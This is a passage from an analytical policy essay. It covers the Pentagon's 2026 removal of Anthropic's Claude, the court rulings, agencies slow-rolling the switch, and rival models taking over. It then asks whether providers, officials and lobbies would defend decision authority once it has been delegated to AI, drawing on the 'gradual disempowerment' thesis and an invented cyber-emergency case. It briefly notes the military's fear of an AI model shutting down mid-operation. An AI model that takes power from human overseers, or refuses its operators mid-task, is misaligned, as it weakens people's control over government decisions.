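Contractors usually fight to keep a customer, but Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Anthropic's main Pentagon agreement was worth up to $200 million over two years, but the company feared that the designation and the ban on dealing with contractors would cost it billions of dollars in 2026 alone. It challenged those measures in court and did not dispute that the Pentagon could choose its own suppliers.

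The lawsuits did little to slow the phase-out. On March 26 a federal judge in California blocked the orders but left the Pentagon free to switch suppliers. In April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a second designation, which Hegseth had made under a different law. The California judge ruled in August that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticizing it. In September the Washington court voted two to one to uphold the second designation, and the majority found it reasonable to treat Anthropic's restrictions as a risk (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case, and Morse thinks it probably will (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

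### Delays, spreadsheets and a bet on a settlement

Some offices stopped using Claude within days. The government's personnel office blocked it at once, and the Treasury had removed it by the end of the following week. A Marine Corps colonel told Janes on March 20 that the Marines would not use Claude in Maven. Capital Brief reported that several defense technology companies also dropped it. Many of these users had probably built little on Claude, and an administrator can switch off a chat assistant in an afternoon.

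Removing Claude was harder where people had built their work around it. In March, Reuters interviewed Pentagon staff, former officials and contractors for an article that Air Force Times published. A Pentagon technologist said some staff were "slow-rolling" the replacement because they were still using Claude to create workflows. Developers did not want to lose the agents, AI programs that carry out a series of steps on their own, that they had built to search large amounts of data. One contractor said career IT staff hated the order because they had finally got military users comfortable with AI. The contractor also thought Claude was the best model available and said xAI's Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question.

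The chief information officer of one federal agency planned to delay the phase-out, betting that Anthropic and the government would settle before the deadline. Suppose moving an office's work to another model costs $1 million, and the office's chief sees a 40 percent chance of a settlement. Waiting has an expected cost of $600,000, since there is a 60 percent chance the office will have to move anyway. Waiting is therefore cheaper than moving now unless a late move would add more than about $667,000 to the cost. If many offices reason this way, much of the work will still be undone as the deadline approaches, and anyone who wants to keep the supplier can cite the disruption that removal would cause.

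The agencies had some reason to bet on a settlement. On March 4, the day Anthropic received its formal designation, Emil Michael, the Pentagon official handling the talks, emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close". In April, news outlets reported that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, was starting to use Mythos, a newer Anthropic model. As late as September, a senior Pentagon official had to reaffirm the blacklist after comments by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick (Curi 2026, *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*). But the two sides did not settle, and delaying gave the agencies only a little extra time.

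Contractors worried about certification, the process by which the military approves a system for its networks. One told Reuters that recertifying systems that ran on Anthropic's products could take months. Joe Saunders, who runs the contractor RunSafe Security, estimated that it takes 12 to 18 months when a new system replaces an existing one. Some firms wondered whether to switch quickly to OpenAI, Google or xAI, or to remove Claude in a way that would let them restore it if the Pentagon relented.

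Most Pentagon staff obeyed. One official said that "no one wants to end their career over this" but called the change wasteful. Staff went back to using Microsoft Excel for some tasks that Claude had handled, such as searching large datasets. A senior official sympathized with developers who had lost Claude's coding tool, but said they should not have relied on a single tool. The staff who delayed had no budget at stake, since the Pentagon would go on paying for AI. Their behavior fits Dunleavy's account, in which officials protect work they enjoy, better than Niskanen's, in which they want larger budgets.

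Companies objected more openly than officials did. Microsoft asked for a pause to avoid hampering soldiers, according to Axios' *Luckey says Pentagon could have been "more forceful" against Anthropic* (2026). Four technology trade associations filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the Washington case, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In the California case, trade associations described canceled contracts and "workflows thrown into disarray", and said some of their members would have to re-engineer products they sold to the government. But Palmer Luckey, who founded the weapons company Anduril, told Axios that the Pentagon could have gone further.

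### Out by October

The Pentagon acted slowly at first. On March 17 its chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said it would take more than a month just to start moving the Iran operations off Claude, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). In June the Pentagon was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements, Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026) reported. In July the Air Force Research Laboratory told its contractors to remove all Anthropic products by September 1, according to TechNews' *封殺速度加快，美空軍內部下令全面移除 Anthropic 期限比五角大廈還早* (2026).

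That date passed with Claude still in use. On September 10 Michael told reporters that about 90 percent of the classified work had moved to other models and that the rest would follow by the end of the month (Vincent 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He did not say how the work was measured. If the figure counted systems or users, the remaining tenth could have included the work that was hardest to move.

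Michael also said that all the Maven work had moved "months ago", but several sources told the BBC that the military had used Claude until early October, including in operations against Iran, according to *不配合「所有合法用途」 美國防部「完全停用」Anthropic Claude AI工具* (吳, 2026), a Taiwanese report on the BBC's story. Claude had supported the Iran campaign from inside Maven, so both accounts can be right only if the military also used Claude outside Maven in those operations, or if a few Maven workflows still ran on it after the main change. The sources were anonymous, and Michael had reason to make the change look smooth.

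The Pentagon confirmed to the BBC at the start of October that it had stopped using Anthropic's products. *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), a South Korean report, puts the delay at about two months after an end-of-August target. But the BBC published its story on October 5, so the delay must have been at most about five weeks.

Seven months is still far less than the 12 to 18 that Saunders had estimated. One likely reason is that Saunders was talking about replacing a whole system, whereas the Pentagon changed the model inside a platform it had already approved. To update Claude, Anthropic has to train a new model, and the Pentagon tests each one before using it. The military therefore already had a routine for replacing models, although developers still had to rebuild the prompts and workflows they had written for Claude.

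The NHS would have had a bigger job than the Pentagon, because its hospitals had built their tools on Palantir's Foundry and removing Palantir would have meant removing that platform. At the Pentagon, Palantir kept its platform and replaced a component made by another company. Within two weeks of Trump's order, Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, said its products would probably work with other models in future, according to Bloomberg's *Palantir Looks to Expand Beyond Anthropic After Pentagon Spat* (2026).

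### Whether the change did harm

The officials and executives who carried out the change say it did no harm. Michael told reporters that it had "been great", and that Maven users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok much faster than either. Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, said on television on October 11 that the Pentagon had already replaced Anthropic's models with no effect on operations (Stan 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*).

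Both had reason to think so, since Michael had led the failed negotiations and Palantir sells the ability to switch between models, which Sankar credits for its commercial growth. Their accounts also don't contradict the complaints that Reuters heard in March. Staff were comparing Claude with the alternatives available then, while Michael was comparing it with models that OpenAI had since improved. The replacement could have been better by September even if staff had worked more slowly for months before that.

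If the BBC's sources are right, the Iran operations kept using Claude until the last weeks. In that case, the lack of disruption was partly due to the missed deadline and shows little about what a sudden withdrawal would have done.

One official told Vincent that they paid for Claude at home and could do in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems. The official was complaining about GenAI.mil, a platform for unclassified work on which users could not build agents or connect the AI to their email. The Pentagon and Anthropic were still negotiating over adding Claude to that platform when they fell out. The government had never provided Claude there, so the complaint is not evidence that the removal did harm.

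### Other models took over the work

The Pentagon removed its supplier within weeks of the deadline but kept relying on AI. Other models took over most of Claude's work.

| | February 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI models for classified work | Claude | Models from OpenAI, Google and xAI |
| Platform for targeting | Palantir's Maven | Palantir's Maven |
| Terms of use | No mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare | Any lawful purpose, with some limits that OpenAI says its contract contains |
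| How staff analyze intelligence and plan strikes | With AI | With AI |

Michael concluded that the Pentagon had been wrong to depend on one model, whoever made it. Having several suppliers makes each easier to replace, because a dispute with one no longer threatens the work. It also makes officials less likely to respond to a dispute by asking whether they need AI for a task at all. Another official at the conference where Michael spoke described refusing to see any work that staff had not run through AI at least once.

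OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of Hegseth's order. Google and xAI also won contracts for classified networks, and all three companies accepted the "all lawful purposes" terms, according to 吳. They could lose business if a later administration brought Claude back or used less AI, so they have a reason to oppose either change. But a group of OpenAI and Google employees, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic.

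Anthropic had asked for limits on how the military used AI. OpenAI says its contract rules out mass domestic surveillance and bars its models from directing autonomous weapons on their own where law or policy requires human control. Critics think these limits are weaker than those Anthropic wanted because they mostly follow existing law. Hegseth had told Anthropic in February that other suppliers would never hold "any veto power" over the department.

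The loss of Anthropic's limits matters less in practice than it may seem, because Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them. The California court found that once the Pentagon had installed a model, Anthropic could not see the military's prompts, alter the model or shut it down. The majority in the Washington court still took seriously Hegseth's warning about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during an operation. The dispute may have a larger effect on other suppliers. Trade associations told the California court that their members feared similar treatment, and a company that wants to set conditions now knows what happened to Anthropic when it refused.

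The case is weak evidence about whether anyone could take decisions back from AI. The president and the defense secretary ordered the change, so staff who resisted it risked their careers, and those who liked AI could expect another model. Both sides accepted that the military would keep using AI, and no one proposed returning the work to people.

Sankar's figures suggest that doing without AI would be much harder than switching suppliers. He said that planning 1,000 strikes for a single day once took 50 people two weeks, and that one person can now do it with AI in four hours. Fifty people working eight hours a day for ten working days put in 4,000 hours, a thousand times as many. Sankar sells the system and may be overstating its benefits, and he insists that AI does not pick the targets. But even if the true ratio were a tenth of that, a commander who could replace Claude with ChatGPT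 in seven months would need to find and train many more planners to work at the same pace without either.

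## Would a coalition defend authority handed to AI?

The Pentagon used Claude to help people make decisions. A future crisis could lead a government to go further and let AI take some decisions without human approval. Suppose the crisis then passes, and someone proposes that people should approve those decisions again. The case for expecting organized resistance has four premises:

1. Restoring human approval would cost some AI providers and officials a great deal.
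2. The people and companies who stood to lose would organize.
3. They would beat their opponents.
4. They would defend the AI's authority itself, not only their own contract or budget.

All four have to be true. If each were 70 percent likely given the ones before it, the conclusion would be 24 percent likely. But AI could also keep its authority with nobody defending it, because the staff who once made the decisions have left or because nobody gets around to asking for it back. Most of the state policies in Freitas-Groff's study seem to have lasted without anyone defending them. So doubts about the coalition are no reason to expect a government to take its authority back.

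### What providers and officials would lose

The companies that make AI models earn far less from governments than from other customers. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million, according to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026). Dubach, in *When AI Labs Become Defense Contractors*, put Anthropic's revenue in February 2026 at about $14 billion a year, so an agreement worth at most $100 million a year would have been less than 1 percent of it. Dubach still thinks government work appeals to companies that lose money, because the income is predictable and lasts for years. Palantir gets about half its revenue from governments, so it has far more to lose.

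The loss also depends on how the government pays. Companies that sell AI models usually charge by the amount of text a model reads and writes. Suppose a benefits office pays $2 for each claim that a model assesses, sends it a million claims a year, and treats the model's decision as final. The provider earns $2 million. If the office restores human approval but the model still assesses every claim, the provider earns the same amount. It earns less only if human approval reduces the number of claims the model assesses. With 60 staff who can each check 5,000 claims a year, the office could handle 300,000 claims, and the provider's income would fall to $600,000.

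The office would lose more than the provider. It would need 200 people instead of 60 to check all the claims. At $90,000 each, the extra 140 would cost $12.6 million a year, nine times the provider's loss of $1.4 million. The office and the finance ministry, which would have to fund them, would have much more reason than the provider to resist. The provider's easiest response would be an approval step too quick to change anything, such as a clerk who confirms hundreds of decisions an hour.

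Providers have also sold to governments at prices so low that they would at first lose almost no revenue if the contracts ended. In August 2025 the General Services Administration, which buys for American federal agencies, announced that OpenAI and Anthropic would offer agencies their models for $1 and Google for 47 cents. As with Palantir's £1 contract, the provider's stake is what the customer might pay later.

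Governments can also adopt AI with little scrutiny when its price is low. Johnson, Silva and colleagues (2025), in *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI*, interviewed 19 employees of seven American cities. They found that staff could acquire free or low-cost AI without the checks that usually come with a government purchase. Five of the cities could not build their own AI tools.

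An agency that can't build an AI system may not be able to judge it either. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) examined 39 completed copies of a fact sheet that American state and local governments ask AI vendors to fill in, with 23 questions on subjects such as a system's data, testing and intended use. The answers often lacked the detail an agency would need to make a decision, partly because vendors treated the form as marketing or feared legal trouble. If such an agency had to decide whether to restore human approval, it would probably have to ask the provider what would go wrong.

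### Whether they would organize

AI companies already have lobbyists. Anthropic spent more than $3.5 million lobbying the federal government in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). In the second quarter it outspent the chip maker Nvidia, as Stan (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington*. In the third quarter OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million, nearly 60 percent more than a year earlier, according to *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* by the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group. POGO's count seems broader than Stan's, since its figures imply about $6.1 million for the second quarter and Stan's add up to $4.4 million.

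Older technology companies still spend more on lobbying. Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter (Gold, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*, 2026). Eleven of the largest technology companies and their trade associations spent $41.8 million in the first half of the year (Issue One, *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day*, 2026).

Smaller companies are arriving too. Oprysko (2026), in *K-Street AI Spending Boom Fueled by Startups and Big Tech*, reported that Washington's lobbying firms earned more than $53 million from AI work in the first quarter, 36 percent more than a year before, and that more than 100 organizations had hired lobbyists for the first time. LaPira found that groups that came to Washington to lobby on homeland security stayed. If the AI newcomers also stay, a government that handed decisions to AI in a crisis would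 face an existing lobby.

So far AI companies have mostly lobbied on subjects other than keeping authority delegated to AI. Anthropic's second-quarter reports list export controls, cybersecurity, AI safety standards, AI in health care and the Energy Department's AI program, while OpenAI's include copyright, privacy and cloud computing. Anthropic also listed Defense Department procurement, the subject closest to delegated authority. Lobbying reports name only broad subjects, so a company could discuss keeping AI in a role under that heading without outsiders finding out.

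The industry's election money was also about regulation. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million that AI companies, executives and investors gave to political groups before the November midterm elections. Most of the spending on candidates came from two networks of super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, whose donors include OpenAI's president and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, wants light regulation under a single national law that overrides state rules. Public First, which has Anthropic's backing, wants stronger safeguards. (Anthropic gave it $20 million on condition that it would not use the money for elections.)

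CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026) found the two camps closer than this suggests. Both accept some regulation, and Public First's head would accept a comprehensive federal law that overrode state laws. New York's RAISE Act, a safety law for the largest AI developers, shows what Leading the Future objects to. The governor pressed lawmakers to weaken the bill's reporting duties and penalties, and Leading the Future supported the weaker version. It then spent about $8 million to defeat Alex Bores, a legislator running for Congress who had pushed for the stronger one.

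None of this money went to defending an AI system's power to make government decisions. But the campaign for a national law could affect that power, because a federal law that overrode state AI rules might also remove state requirements for human review. The RAISE episode suggests that when an AI system's authority comes up for renewal, providers might accept human approval in principle and then bargain over how it works and who pays for mistakes.

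### Influence without lobbyists

Providers may not need to lobby an agency that already asks for their advice. Under the 2025 agreements, all four companies were to give the Pentagon feedback on its strategies for adopting AI, and Google's agreement had the company "inform" that strategy. The companies were also to forecast the risks of their own future products. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute told The Intercept that this was a conflict of interest. An amendment from February 2026 provides for OpenAI engineers to work inside military commands. An official deciding whether people should take a task back from AI could therefore be working near an employee of the company whose system performs it. That employee might also know the system's faults better than anyone else there, so the advice could support either keeping the AI on the task or returning it to people.

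For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts about how the industry influences policy. Fifteen named agenda-setting, or influencing what policymakers pay attention to, as a way for the industry to get what it wants. Thirteen named advocacy, which includes lobbying, and nine named information management. The interviews record what experts believed, not how often these methods worked, and they took place before the industry's big election spending.

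*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) points to features of AI that make capture more likely: rapid change, officials who know less about the technology than companies do, and resources concentrated in a few firms.

Written comments on proposed rules, one of the few channels that outsiders can inspect, give little support to this worry. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 2,664 comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. For comments of the same length, businesses supplied less evidence than other commenters, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and legal sources. Tran and colleagues conclude that companies do not capture regulators by controlling information through comments alone. But a company that can brief an agency in person has less need to put its best evidence in a public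 file.

### Who would stand against them

The midterms suggest that AI money does not easily overcome voter opposition. AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Their biggest general election bet was $4.8 million for Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate, who lost to a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". On the same night, voters rejected AI data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

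The two networks also spent against each other. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, found that $21.3 million of the $50.7 million they spent on primaries went to Bores's primary. Bores lost to another candidate who had campaigned on AI safety. Fortune (2026) reported that it was the only race up to then in which both networks had fought. Sledge found that they later avoided close races, and that only 5 percent of their direct spending went to contested general elections.

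These results are weaker evidence about a rollback than they seem. Voters who oppose a data center nearby may not care whether software or an official freezes a suspicious payment. Candidates backed by Leading the Future had won 25 of the 26 primaries decided by early July, though a super PAC can raise its success rate by choosing favorites. Congress often renews emergency powers in spending or defense bills that few voters follow, which helps organized groups.

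Public employees are the most likely organized opponents of handing authority to AI. An agency that hands decisions to AI usually needs fewer people, and the employees it no longer needs lose much more than any taxpayer does. They may also have a union that lobbies for them. In 2023 and again in 2024, the Teamsters, who represent truck drivers, persuaded California's legislature to pass bills requiring a trained person aboard heavy self-driving trucks, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed both. In December 2024, New York enacted a law that protects state employees from losing hours or duties to AI, the Associated Press reported.

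Public employees would have to act early, because automation shrinks their union. Suppose a benefits office employs 400 people to decide claims. A strike would stop payments, so a government that wanted to automate the work would have to bargain. Once a model decides the claims and only 60 employees remain to check its decisions, a strike would stop only the checking. The other 340 would have retired or found new jobs, and most would no longer pay dues. In an emergency, the government may automate before the union can respond, and the union would be much weaker by the time of the renewal.

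Other groups could join the employees. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists education, health care, finance, law and the media among the entrenched interests that AI could threaten. Some already lobby. Bloomberg Government found that the American Society of Composers, Authors, and Publishers paid more to registered lobbyists in 2025 than Anthropic did. But music publishers want payment for songs and would gain nothing from requiring a human signature on benefit decisions. Doctors and lawyers would care more if the government had given AI the decisions they used to make.

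Failures could also turn people against an arrangement. In half of the 61 cancelled systems that Redden and colleagues found, the agency itself had doubted that the system worked. Much depends on who notices the failure. A mistaken airport closure makes the news within an hour, but if an AI system wrongly refuses a benefit to a thousand people, each may think they alone had bad luck. Officials can then escape blame without meaning to, because nobody puts the complaints together.

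### Their contract or the AI's authority

A provider that fights to keep a contract may not want the authority that came with it. OpenAI told The Intercept that its Pentagon agreement rules out using its technology for "high-stakes automated decisions", and Anthropic lost its Pentagon work over its own limits on use. If these companies mean what they say, they would refuse much of the authority a government might offer them in a crisis, and would not lobby to keep it.

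Liability gives AI providers another reason for caution. When an official approves an AI system's recommendation, the government is usually liable for the result. If the system acts alone, the people it harms have more reason to sue the company that made it, so a provider might prefer to keep a person in the process. A provider would have less reason for this caution if the government protected it from lawsuits, as American law has done since 2005 for makers of vaccines and drugs used in declared emergencies. It would also have a further privilege to defend.

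Competition between providers could help opponents, but only up to a point. Suppose four companies could do work that earns $20 million a year in profit, and the current supplier has a 70 percent chance of winning the next contract while the other three have 10 percent each. The supplier's expected gain from keeping AI in the role is $14 million a year, and each rival's is $2 million. Rivals will attack the supplier's price and record, but all four gain if the government keeps using AI. Replacing the supplier does not remove the lobby, because the new supplier then has the largest stake. In the Claude phase-out, companies that had accepted the Pentagon's terms took over the work, so one provider's refusal did not reduce the military's use of AI.

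Officials have a more direct interest in the authority than any company does. The intelligence agencies fought for Section 702 even though no supplier's income depended on the wording of the law. If the authority were being rolled back, providers would probably focus on defending their contracts, and the agency on defending the authority. They could still help each other, with the provider supplying technical arguments and the agency saying that it needs the provider.

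### States that need people less

The argument so far assumes that displaced workers and voters can still resist in the usual ways. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues doubt this. They think governments serve citizens partly because citizens vote and partly because governments depend on them, and that AI could weaken both incentives.

Kulveit and colleagues describe three ways governments depend on their citizens. Most governments rely on taxes that working people pay, so they have an interest in education and prosperity. Governments also need police and soldiers, who can refuse orders and who come from the population they would have to suppress. Finally, people write, interpret and enforce the law, which leaves room for judgment and mercy. If AI produced most of the income, staffed much of the security forces and drafted the rules, a government would need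 its citizens less in all three ways. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with "rentier states", which rely on income such as oil revenue and are freer to ignore their people.

Governments could give AI authority without any conspiracy. They would adopt it because rival countries did, because it was cheaper, and because software does not build its own power base or disobey on principle. Kulveit and colleagues think elections could continue while politicians relied on AI to tell them which laws to pass and what existing laws meant. Unions would lose leverage because employers could replace their members with AI. On this view, a coalition defending AI's authority would not need to be strong, because its opponents would grow weaker every year.

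The comparison with oil is open to dispute. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over long periods and reported in 2011 that growing reliance on oil and minerals had not generally made governments more authoritarian. In 2014 Jørgen Andersen and Michael Ross replied that oil began protecting autocrats in the 1970s, when governments took control of the income. Norway was a settled democracy before it found oil and has remained one. If AI resembles oil, countries with strong institutions might keep them, and those without might find them harder to build.

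Retired people are a second difficulty for the theory. They do not serve in the army, mostly do not work, and pay less tax than people in mid-career, yet they defend their pensions better than almost any other group. Votes and organization seem to protect people whose labor the state does not need. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that retirees live among workers who expect to retire themselves, and that nobody has seen a democracy in which most adults were economically unnecessary. This is reasonable, but it also means no existing country can test the theory.

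A government that lets AI make only one kind of decision in an emergency still needs taxpayers, teachers and soldiers. Sienicki and Sienicki accept that delegation alone does not permanently disempower people, because they may keep effective decision rights, ways to replace the system and institutions that can revise the arrangement. AI could also strengthen citizens, for instance by helping a claimant appeal or a small union read a thousand-page contract. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that this help might depend on systems that people could not check.

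Their argument therefore has little bearing on whether one emergency delegation would survive its first renewal. It applies more to the tenth renewal, after many agencies had made similar delegations and the people who knew how to do the work had retired.

### An invented case: cutting off networks during a cyberattack

This case and all its numbers are invented. Attackers use AI to break into hospitals, power companies and ministries. An intruder needs about ten minutes to spread from one machine to a whole network, but the national cyber agency takes 40 minutes to decide to disconnect the network. The government issues a six-month emergency order that lets an AI system disconnect any of 30,000 networks from the internet without human approval.

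A provider runs the system for $50 million a year, $40 million for monitoring the networks and $10 million for the automatic cut-offs. The agency had 60 analysts who made these decisions around the clock. It moves 45 of them to other work.

In six months the system cuts off 400 networks. Investigators later find that 370 had intruders and 30 did not. One of the mistakes leaves a hospital's laboratory offline for nine hours. Then the attacks die down, and the legislature has to decide whether to renew the order, require a person to approve each cut-off, or end the program.

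| Party | Stake | What it would do at renewal |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | $40 million a year for watching networks, $10 million for automatic cut-offs, and possible lawsuits over mistakes | Fight hard for the contract; accept human approval, or ask for legal protection if the system keeps acting alone |
| Rival providers | A chance of winning the contract | Ask for a new competition and praise the use of AI |
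| Agency's director | Blame if an attack spreads while someone waits for approval; the job of rebuilding the team | Ask for full renewal and cite the 370 intrusions |
| Analysts and their union | 45 posts | Ask for human approval around the clock |
| Hospitals | Danger to patients from a wrong cut-off, or from an attack | Ask for a person to approve any cut-off of a hospital |
| Power companies | A regional blackout if an attack succeeds | Support renewal, with a direct line to the agency |
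| Finance ministry | $5.4 million a year to restore 45 analysts at $120,000 each | Stay quiet and hope nobody asks for the money |

The provider has four times as much at stake in the contract as in the automatic cut-offs, so it would accept human approval to save the contract. The director is the main defender of the AI's authority. The director's figure of 370 intrusions is accurate, but it does not show how many of them a person could have stopped in time.

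Whether people could approve every cut-off depends on how many analysts the agency assigns to the job. An analyst with no other duties could approve a cut-off in five minutes, fast enough to stop an intruder who needs ten. A post staffed day and night takes about five people, so the original 60 analysts filled 12 posts and could approve 144 cut-offs an hour. The 15 who remain fill three posts and could approve 36. On the worst night of the crisis, the system cut off 90 networks in an hour. The director can truthfully tell the legislature that human approval would fail in another such attack, but only because the agency moved the other 45 analysts.

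The hospitals are the strongest opponents. They are few, they have an association, and each of them knows what happened to the laboratory. The union wants the same thing but now has only 15 members in the unit. A likely result is a compromise in which the legislature requires human approval for hospitals, which 15 analysts can manage, and renews the rest of the order for a year while the agency rebuilds its team. British ministers similarly extended Palantir's platform because there was no time to replace it. The director has little reason to hurry the rebuilding, and the finance ministry has a reason to delay the money for it.

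Two changes to the case could reverse this result. If the attacks had hit no power company or ministry and the mistakes had closed ten hospitals, few legislators would have wanted to renew the order. And if the order had required the agency to keep all 60 analysts on duty, practicing approvals while the system ran, the legislature could have restored human approval on the day the order expired. The 45 posts would have cost $5.4 million a year, about a tenth of what the agency paid the provider. The director could not have argued that there were no analysts to do the work, and would have had to argue that the system did it better.
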